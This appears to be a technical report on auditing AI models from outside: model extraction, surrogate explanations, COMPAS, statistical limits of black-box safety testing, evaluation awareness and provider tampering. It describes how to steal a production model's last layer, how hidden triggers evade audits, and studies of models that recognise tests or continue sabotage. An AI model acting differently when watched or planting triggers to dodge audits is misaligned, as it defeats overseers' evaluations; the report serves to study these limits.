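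A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, so an attacker can't recover it by solving equations. But the service returned a confidence value with each answer, which Tramèr and colleagues used to identify the input's path through the tree. They varied the inputs and noted where the path changed. With only the final labels, they could still make copies of several types of model that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but this took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations.

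Agreement depends on which inputs the tester uses. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on data like the training data and on 10,000 inputs spread evenly over everything the model accepts. Suppose the lender serves 1,000 postcodes. In an even spread, half the applications would arrive at night, so about 5 of the 10,000 would meet the hidden conditions. Among 10,000 of the lender's real applications, the expected number is 1. A copy without the rule could score at least 99.95% on either test.

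Later researchers copied small neural networks almost exactly. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output bends wherever a unit switches on, and an attacker who finds the bends can work back to the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why this approach doesn't extend to commercial language models. Those models are far larger and have components that the method can't handle, and they take words as inputs, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts.

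### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues managed to recover one layer. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of activations. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the openly available LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 activations at that point. In symbols,

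z = W g

where g is the list of h activations, W is a table of weights with one row per token, and z is the list of scores.

In a tiny model with three tokens and one activation, W might be (1, 2, −1). An activation of 3 then gives scores of (3, 6, −3), and an activation of 0.5 gives (0.5, 1, −0.5). Every list of scores is a multiple of every other, which shows that the model has only one activation. With h activations, at most h lists can be linearly independent, and each further list is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find the model's width by collecting more than h lists and counting how many are independent.

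The same lists almost determine W. In the tiny model, doubling the weights to (2, 4, −2) and halving the activation leaves the scores unchanged. In a larger one, for any invertible table of numbers G,

W g = (W G)(G⁻¹ g)

so W and W G fit the answers equally well. Carlini and colleagues prove that exact recovery of W is impossible for transformers of the usual design, even for someone who sees every score.

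Commercial services didn't show all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. This report calls that grey-box access. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, then compared each with a fixed reference token and subtracted the bias.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but omits those figures at OpenAI's request. OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed the widths. An auditor could use such a measurement to help check which model a provider is serving.

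OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues proposed was to forbid queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities, because the combination made the attack about ten times cheaper. Such a defence also takes information away from outside auditors, who use the same interface as everyone else.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reconstruct more than one layer. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the answers don't contain enough information to do so, and that a cleverer attack wouldn't help. Khilar built a small artificial network and changed the layer below the last one without changing any output, apart from rounding errors. One change added two units that received the same inputs and cancelled each other out, so no query could reveal the number of units. Another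 altered weights that only matter for combinations of activations that never occur. Of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer, 1,792 could vary in this way.

Khilar, the sole author of this preprint, studied a toy model and leaves open whether a similar proof is possible for realistic networks. The hidden weights don't affect the outputs Khilar examined, so they don't undermine claims about those outputs, but they matter if the auditor wants to describe how the network is built.

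### Stand-in models and local explanations

An auditor who can't copy a model can build a simpler stand-in, often called a surrogate. The auditor usually queries the model on many inputs, then trains something readable, such as a short decision tree, to predict the model's answers. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model.

A simple stand-in may fit poorly across all applicants but well around one of them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built on this idea in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, which introduced LIME. To explain a decision about applicant x, LIME makes many altered versions of x, queries the model on each and fits a weighted sum g to the answers. It chooses g to make

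Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where f is the model, z runs over the altered applications and π(z) gives more weight to those closer to x. A further term penalises explanations that use many inputs. For an ordinary daytime applicant, LIME applied to the lender's log-odds should return weights close to 0.1 and 0.3. If the altered versions meet the hidden conditions as rarely as real applications do, a run of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none that does.

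SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S keep this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes v, and averages over every possible order. With two inputs, the share of the first is

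φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Real models have too many inputs for the software to try every order, so it usually estimates the result from samples. Both methods can work from queries alone, unlike methods that use gradients or activations.

Such an explanation can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact, as in the case of the lender's rule. Suppose 1 application in 10 arrives at night and, independently, 1 in 1,000 comes from the postcode. Suppose also that we use SHAP to explain a refusal that the hidden rule caused.

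| What SHAP holds fixed | Average effect of the rule on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither input | −0.01 |
| Night only | −0.1 |
| Postcode only | −10 |
| Both | −100 |

The formula assigns about −55 to the postcode and −45 to the hour. The auditor can use these values to decide which inputs to investigate. But neither input has any effect alone, although the values suggest that either would be enough to have an application refused. The formula would give this applicant the same two values at a different lender with separate penalties of 55 for the postcode and 50 for applying at night. That lender would refuse almost everyone who applied at night.

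Other explanations allow exceptions by design. An anchor, one of the kinds Yadav and colleagues analyse, is a region around an applicant in which at least a chosen share of cases get the same decision. If the required share is 99%, "Income above 45,000 means approval" would qualify as an anchor for the lender, and the cases decided by the hidden rule would be among the exceptions. A provider can also build a model so that explanations of these kinds are misleading.

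Two models that agree on sampled inputs may therefore still differ on inputs that nobody tried, and they may reach the same answers in different ways. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must either both have it or both lack it. By this definition, whether changing the postcode ever changes a decision is testable, but whether the model estimates the ethnic make-up of postcodes along the way is not, as in the earlier example of two lenders whose models give identical answers.

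### The COMPAS formula

The best-known attempt to infer a secret formula from outside concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe score that US courts have used to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Among those who had not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as medium or high risk.

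The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race. To see whether scores still differed by race among otherwise similar defendants, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores, as a kind of stand-in for the model. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later offences, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) disputed this finding in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They plotted the scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with few other factors raising their score. According to Northpointe's documentation, age had a fixed weight in the formula, which would make this lower edge a straight line. The researchers instead found a curve that fell steeply among the youngest defendants and then flattened.

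ProPublica had sorted ages into three broad bands. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a regression using these bands could attribute part of the effect of age to race. When Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted their estimated age curve from the score, adding race did little to help predict the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

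This shows that a formula without a separate race effect could fit the data, but it doesn't show that Northpointe used such a formula. Neither group had most of the answers to the 137-question questionnaire, which covers subjects including work, housing and friends. Some of the missing answers could act as substitutes for race. Both groups also had only a file of past scores, so they couldn't run paired tests. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores, but could not tell whether someone had typed in the wrong information or the formula had worked as its maker intended.

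## What does it prove when black-box tests find nothing?

In many audits the model passes every test, unlike in ProPublica's, which found a difference in scores. Passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that a model can't fail, though a single failure would prove that it can. How much a clean result proves depends on how the auditor chose the tests.

### Clean results from random tests

Suppose a model fails on a share ε of the inputs it receives in use, and an auditor tests it on m of those inputs, chosen at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − ε of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is

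(1 − ε)ᵐ

The lender's hidden rule applies to 1 application in 10,000. If an auditor submits 1,000 random applications, the probability that none of them triggers the rule is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

The same expression gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. The auditor works out how high ε would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − ε)ᵐ = 0.05

m ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

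When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, so ε ≈ 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which means that if the rate were 0.3% or more, at most 5% of such audits would come out clean. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

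A chatbot that fails in 0.3% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it has a million conversations a day, it fails 3,000 times a day.

To plan an audit, the auditor can turn the formula round. Finding at least one failure with probability 1 − η takes about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

tests. For a failure that affects 1 input in 10,000, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 tests and a 99% chance about 46,000. For 1 in a million, a 95% chance takes 3 million.

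One failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the upper limit only from 0.3% to about 0.47%, but it would disprove any claim that the model never fails.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/m. The limit applies to the whole population, not to each group in it. If only 50 of the 1,000 applications came from one group, the limit for that group is about 6%. The figures also assume that the provider runs the same model in the audit as in ordinary use, without tampering. Since a language model's output is usually partly random, the model may fail on a question it has just answered safely.

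The rule of three doesn't apply to an automated search because the search doesn't sample ordinary use. When such a search finds nothing, the result is convincing only to the extent that the search has found failures known to exist.

### When the tests differ from use

Test inputs seldom have the same mix as the inputs a model receives in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large an auditor's error can be as a result. It is a single-author preprint, and some of its proofs are sounder than others.

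Srivastava considers a model that gives the same answers as a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in use. This needn't involve deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

Let ℓ₁ be the average harm on triggers and ℓ₀ the average harm on other inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If p is the actual share of triggers in use, the risk in use is

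R = pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀

Writing L for the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, Srivastava proves that an auditor who draws m random test inputs, and sees none from use, must have an average error of at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one, however the auditor turns the results into an estimate of R.

With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test contains a trigger. The auditor then sees the same evidence from both models and must give both the same estimate. The models' true risks differ by at least δL, so the auditor's errors on the two average at least δL/2. The average error is therefore at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, twice the bound Srivastava claims. Srivastava counts an error only when the estimate is closer to the wrong model's risk, so the published bound is correct but weaker than it could be.

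Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in use, and the model always does harm on triggers and never otherwise. With 10,000 tests, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, and Srivastava's bound is

(0.5 × 1 / 4) × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.113

The shorter argument gives 0.226. There is a 90% chance that all 10,000 tests find no failures, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.03%. That bound would be correct for inputs like the tests, but the model would do harm half the time in use.

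With 300,000 tests, Srivastava's bound would fall to about 0.006, because the tests would probably include a trigger. But an auditor who doesn't know ε can't tell how many tests are enough. An auditor who finds a trigger still needs to know how often such inputs occur in use.

### Auditors who choose their queries

An auditor can also choose each query in light of earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava's bound is

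(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, it comes to about 0.000002, about 50,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. To defeat any search strategy, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every new query has the same small chance of hitting one. But triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so the model does little harm. The result therefore doesn't show that a careful search would miss a model that misbehaves half the time.

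But such a model is possible. Suppose it misbehaves whenever an input contains a secret password of 20 binary digits, like the password in Angluin's machine, and every input it receives in use contains that password. An auditor who tries 10,000 different passwords has about a 1% chance of finding the right one.

Srivastava reaches a similar conclusion using trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. An input is a trigger if one half of it is the function's output for the other half. Whoever holds the key can make every input in use a trigger, while an auditor who can't compute the function has to guess. The proof has a gap, because anyone can predict some outputs of some of these functions. For example, the widely used RSA function raises a number to a power, so 1 always gives 1, and the auditor could submit that pair. The simple password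 avoids this problem and needs no cryptography. In either case, somebody would have to build the trigger into the model on purpose and control the inputs it receives in use.

### What the white-box result assumes

Srivastava also argues that white-box access overcomes these limits. The argument assumes that the auditor has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and guesses whether an input is a trigger. The auditor must also know how often the probe is right, both on triggers and on other inputs, and have a sample of the inputs the model receives in use.

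The first step of the method is sound. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input and triggers make up 10% of use, it will flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of inputs. The auditor can correct for the false alarms:

(0.18 − 0.10) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.10

The next step estimates the harm on each kind of input, but the last line of the proof wrongly treats pℓ₁ as ℓ₁. If triggers always cause harm and other inputs never do, the true risk in this example is 0.10, but the method's estimate tends towards 0.012 as the sample grows. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem.

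Even a corrected version would not be a fair comparison between white-box and black-box access, because only the white-box auditor gets inputs from real use. The theorem requires about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. By a standard formula that Srivastava also quotes, an auditor who could grade the model's answers to real inputs would need only about 740, and would not need a probe. Most of the white-box auditor's advantage therefore comes from seeing real inputs. A probe could still help where nobody can tell from an answer whether it is harmful. But to measure how often the probe is right on triggers, the auditor needs known triggers, and an audit that finds nothing doesn't supply any.

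### Can models recognise a test?

Srivastava's unsafe models are worst cases, and the preprint doesn't claim that trained models resemble them. A language model would resemble them if it could distinguish tests from real use and behaved well only in tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction met a real need or was designed to assess the model. The record's score was the share of "test" answers.

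The researchers summarised the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model had the highest AUROC. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had tested nine models on 1,000 records and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent, but the two sets of records differ too much for a direct comparison.

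The results also depend on the method. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models, and the choice of questions changed the AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the questions draw attention to the possibility of a test. Treating them as an upper limit assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

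Recognition at this level would not reliably hide bad behaviour from a large and varied set of tests. Suppose a model misbehaved whenever it thought a conversation was real, and mistook 10% of tests for real use. If its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving. But tests from one benchmark often share the same giveaways, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. A model could also misbehave only when it was very confident that nobody was testing it, and an AUROC doesn't show how often that would happen.

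Some models mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in tests designed to detect scheming, a result cited by Li and colleagues. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic saw the rate of such remarks rise from 20% to 80%.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested can understate how much it recognises. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes on the activations of six openly available models, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or a test. At the layer where they worked best, the probes separated real user requests from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test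 questions contained no sign that it recognised a test. The real requests and the test questions also differed in topic and style, which may account for some of the separation.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed patterns in the model's activations that they associated with ideas like fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing tests had been improving the model's results, although suppressing a pattern may have other effects too.

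Other studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the research company Goodfire and AISI found that newer openly available models mention being tested more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which Heidari and colleagues cite, concludes that the effect is limited.

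A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI in July 2026, distinguishes a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated from one that thinks its conduct is being tested. The first may attack a computer system because it believes no real system is at risk, so the test overestimates the danger, whereas the second may hold back because it expects a bad mark, so the test underestimates the danger. In their reasoning during the simulated tests, all the models except GPT-6 Astra described the services they were using as real more often than as simulated.

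A clean result may also depend on how the test begins. UK AISI looked for models that would sabotage research without prompting and found none. When it had models continue from a point where sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned that its methods were still in development and that evaluation awareness was increasing.

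Some evaluators have concluded that they can't interpret a clean result. Heidari and colleagues mention one who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is less pessimistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Mallen said it is very hard to know whether results apply beyond the settings tested, but there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

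### Testing on real traffic

Auditors can reduce the difference between tests and use by taking their test inputs from real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to do this before a model is released. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, delete the last reply and have the new model write another.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes.

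The rule of three applies to a random sample of such conversations, so if a million of them contained no failures, the upper limit would be 3 failures in a million. But the limit applies only to the kind of traffic sampled. OpenAI left out business customers, its coding tool, software that connects directly to its models, and users who had not agreed to let it use their data. A new model may also attract different uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends keeping traditional tests for rare dangers, which ordinary conversations may never contain.

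Replacing the last reply also leaves the old model's earlier replies in the conversation. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages and found that the kind of model in the original conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

### Monitoring after release

A provider can also monitor a model for failures in use, where the inputs are real. Monitoring doesn't prevent the first failure, but it can limit how many follow. A monitor that detects half of all failures will, on average, first raise an alarm at the second failure. That delay may be acceptable for wrongly refused loans, which the lender can reconsider, but not for irreversible harm.

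The provider has to monitor the right things. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that common measures such as clicks, speed and how many users return show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers. The lender's usual statistics might show a healthy number of loans and no sign of the postcode rule.

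Failures found in use can improve later tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It reports that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. A clean result may no longer hold after a system changes. UK AISI suggests testing again whenever a provider significantly changes a released system, such as by giving it web search or fine-tuning it for a specialised field.

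### Restricting the inputs

Srivastava lists constraints on a system's design among the possible remedies. One such constraint is to limit the model's inputs. If the lender stopped passing the time of an application to its model, no rule could depend on the hour unless another input revealed it. An auditor could confirm that the time was left out by checking which data the lender's software sends to the model, without submitting any applications.

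An auditor can test every possible input if there are few enough. If the lender serves 1,000 postcodes and records application times only to the hour, there are 24,000 combinations of hour and postcode. Submitting the same well-paid applicant with each combination would certainly expose the hidden rule. If every application succeeded, that would prove that neither the hour nor the postcode can make the model reject this particular applicant, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

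Testing every possible input is impossible for a chatbot that accepts free text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens. But if a bank's chatbot offered a menu of 50 questions instead of a text box, treated each question as a new conversation and made no random choices, an auditor could read every answer it can give.

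## What if the model's provider tampers with the audit?

An auditor who has read every answer a bank's chatbot can give still has to trust the bank to give its customers the same answers, and that trust can be misplaced. In 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's response to Japanese regulators who were searching for scams in its Ad Library, a search tool for advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026). The regulators' searches then made the whole service appear to have fewer scams than it did.

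A provider can alter the model's answers during an audit, or answer honestly and change the model afterwards. A provider can do either with a simple model, whereas only a sophisticated model could detect a test and change its own behaviour.

### Altering a few answers

In the earlier audit, the lender's model approved 120 of 200 applicants from one group and 100 of 200 from another, a demographic parity gap of 10 points. Changing one answer moves its group's approval rate by half a point. If the regulator allows a gap of 9 points, the lender can pass by refusing one more applicant from the first group and approving one more from the second.

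In general, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues show that the number of answers a provider must alter is at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

rounded up, where d is the true gap in the sample, ε is the largest gap allowed and n_min is the size of the smaller group. Here that gives (0.10 − 0.09) × 200 = 2. If only 40 of the 400 applicants came from the smaller group, one altered answer could move the gap by 2.5 points, so one would be enough.

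The auditor can include some queries whose true answers it already knows, for example because it has submitted them through the lender's public website. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues call these canaries. If the lender can't recognise them and alters m of its n answers, the chance that k canaries expose it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With two alterations in 400 answers, five canaries have a 2.5% chance of exposing the lender and 50 have a 22% chance.

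### Manipulation-proof audits

A lender that answers every query honestly can still replace its model the next day. If it is careful, the new model will give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor might submit them again. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, defined a manipulation-proof audit to deal with this possibility. Suppose the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. After the queries, some models of that type remain consistent with all the answers. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate μ̂ satisfies

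|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every consistent model h, where μ(h) is that model's parity gap. The company may then switch to any of these models without making the estimate wrong by more than ε.

This can take few queries if the auditor knows that the model is simple. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a certain income and can change only the threshold. With about ten queries, the auditor can narrow the threshold to a range such as 39,900 to 40,000. Moving the threshold within that range affects only applicants whose incomes fall inside it, so the gap can hardly change.

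Yan and Zhang also give an example in which the auditor has no such knowledge. The model always refuses one group, but the company may use any rule for the n members of the other, so the gap is the share of the second group that the model approves. An auditor can estimate this share to within 25 percentage points, with 90% confidence, from about 24 random queries, however large the group is.

Now suppose the model refuses everyone, and the auditor has queried s of the second group's n members. The company could keep refusing everyone, for a gap of 0, or start approving everyone the auditor didn't query, for a gap of (n − s)/n. Both models would match every answer the auditor has received. A single estimate can be within 25 points of both gaps only if they are no more than 50 points apart, so the auditor must query at least half the group. For a group of 10,000, that is 5,000 queries instead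 of 24. A margin of 2 points would require 9,600.

Most types of model fall somewhere between these two cases. Choosing the best queries is also hard. Yan and Zhang prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can in general closely approximate the smallest number of queries needed. They offer a practical method that may use more queries than that minimum.

### Flexible models leave more room

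Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, extended the pessimistic case. If a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, an answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the others. The auditor then can't do better than to query people at random, in suitable proportions from each group. The same holds if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the company uses. After the auditor has queried a share a of one group and b of the other, the gaps of the consistent models span a range of

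2 − (a + b)

Before any queries, the range is 2 wide, because the gap can run from −1, when the model approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, to 1, when it does the reverse. Querying a tenth of each group narrows the range only to 1.8.

Real models can't fit every pattern equally well, so the researchers measured the range for four types: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 settings in all on data about students' exam results, defendants (COMPAS) and adults' incomes. For each setting, they queried a random tenth of the dataset and looked for models that were consistent with the answers but had gaps as far apart as possible. The better a type of model could fit random labels, the wider the range. On the student and income data, the range came close to 2 for the most flexible models.

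The settings that gave the most accurate models were mostly easy to audit, except on the small student dataset. But a company that wanted to evade an audit could choose other settings. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model type and dataset, the settings that left the most room for manipulation reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

These results don't show that a company could discriminate heavily while losing so little accuracy. The accuracy figures are for the best model available with those settings, whereas the most extreme gaps come from models that sort the remaining applicants mostly by group. A lender using such a model would refuse many people who would have repaid their loans.

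Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company with unlimited flexibility can widen the gap after an audit. Let N be the number of people whose answers it would change to make the gap as wide as possible: everyone it refuses in the favoured group and everyone it approves in the other. If the auditor can query B people, the company can always widen the gap by at least

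(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose the lender has 5,000 applicants in each group and approves 3,000 from the first and 2,500 from the second. Then N is 2,000 + 2,500 = 4,500. Even if an auditor with 400 queries spends them all on these people, the lender can widen the gap by 4,100/5,000, or 82 points, to a total of 92. To keep the increase below 5 points, the auditor would need more than 4,250 queries.

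In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found much smaller changes than their formula allows, because those models couldn't fit every pattern. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the company could change very little once the auditor had queried the model about more than roughly 50 people. The formula therefore shows how little the answers alone can guarantee, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular lender could do.

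### Hiding the audit queries

A provider can't tailor its answers to the audit if it doesn't know which queries the auditor will use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit that works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the table later without detection.
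3. The auditor chooses some of the candidates at random and retrieves their answers without revealing its choice.

The last step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains the answers (1, 0, 1) and the auditor wants the third. It encrypts the list (0, 0, 1) and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which it can do without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the total, 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The provider never learns which answer the auditor wanted, and the auditor sees only that answer.

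The retrieval itself takes little time. After some preparation, each retrieval took about a millisecond with a table of 128 kibibytes and 3.6 seconds with one of 8 gibibytes. The provider's main extra work is running its model on the whole candidate set.

Suppose the lender has to answer 2,000 candidate queries, half from each group, of which the auditor will use 400. To hide a one-point excess across the whole set, it must alter ten answers instead of two. That is the same share as before, so a canary is no more likely to expose it. But the gap in the auditor's sample will differ by chance from the gap in the full set. A lender that alters just enough answers to bring the full set's gap down to the limit will therefore fail about half the time, and it must alter more to be confident of passing.

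The published results may overstate how many more alterations the provider needs. In a test on COMPAS data, the provider tried to hide half of a 16-point racial gap from an auditor with 50 canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised. In an ordinary audit, the provider needed 39 alterations, and the auditor had a 68% chance of detecting them. With hidden queries, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues assumed 156 alterations and calculated a 90% chance of detection. But 156 alterations would remove the whole gap, not just half of it. Their theorem gives a number that is enough to pass, which may be more than the provider needs. By a standard normal approximation, about 94 alterations would give the provider the 80% chance of passing that the test aimed for, and the auditor would then have about a 75% chance of detecting them.

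Tampering is still hard to detect when one group is small. On a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 canaries had less than a 3% chance of exposing the provider, even with hidden queries. The provider also knows the candidate set, so it can treat everyone in it fairly and other people differently. An auditor could avoid sharing a candidate set by having the provider run its model directly on encrypted queries, but this takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model.

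### Comparing the audit with public answers

Many platforms give auditors a separate interface from the one the public uses. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that an auditor who sees only the audit interface can't detect such discrepancies, because answers the provider has altered to meet the standard look just like a fair model's answers.

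They propose comparing the audit answers with a second source that the provider doesn't control, such as decisions that members of the public have received. The two sources seldom match perfectly. The public data may give an applicant's name but not their gender, for example, so the auditor has to guess the gender before comparing the records. Suppose the auditor's method of matching is right with probability p. An honest provider will then produce mismatches at a rate of 1 − p. If the provider has altered a share γ of the answers, the rate becomes

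γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The first term counts altered answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second counts honest answers that it matched wrongly.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on income data, using names to guess gender with 94.2% accuracy. In 127 comparisons, an honest provider would produce about 7 mismatches on average, while one that had altered 10% of the answers would produce about 19. If the auditor raises an alarm at 13 or more mismatches, it will wrongly accuse an honest provider less than 5% of the time. In their experiment, the auditor detected tampering 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries.

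The auditor must get its figure for p from an independent source, such as a census. A provider that supplies the figure can understate the accuracy and pass off altered answers as matching errors. The public data must also be genuine. An alarm shows that the two interfaces differ, but the auditor needs a separate test to show whether the public one is unfair.

An auditor can also check the answers against facts it already has, such as whether the people in its sample repaid their loans. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses when this kind of check can detect manipulation. If the provider knows exactly which facts the auditor has, it can make its altered answers match them. The paper notes that a one-time audit can't prevent a provider from changing its model later, so the auditor would have to repeat the check.

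### Testing which model a service runs

An auditor of a language model may want to know whether a service is running the model it claims to run. A provider can save money by storing the weights less precisely (quantization) or by substituting a smaller model. Because outputs are partly random, the service and a trusted copy of the model can answer the same prompt differently even if they are identical, so the auditor has to compare many answers from each.

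Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar the answers were within each collection and between the two. In the simplest case, each answer is a single word. Suppose the trusted copy says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service says "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service agree with probability 0.52. One from each agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The test statistic is

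0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

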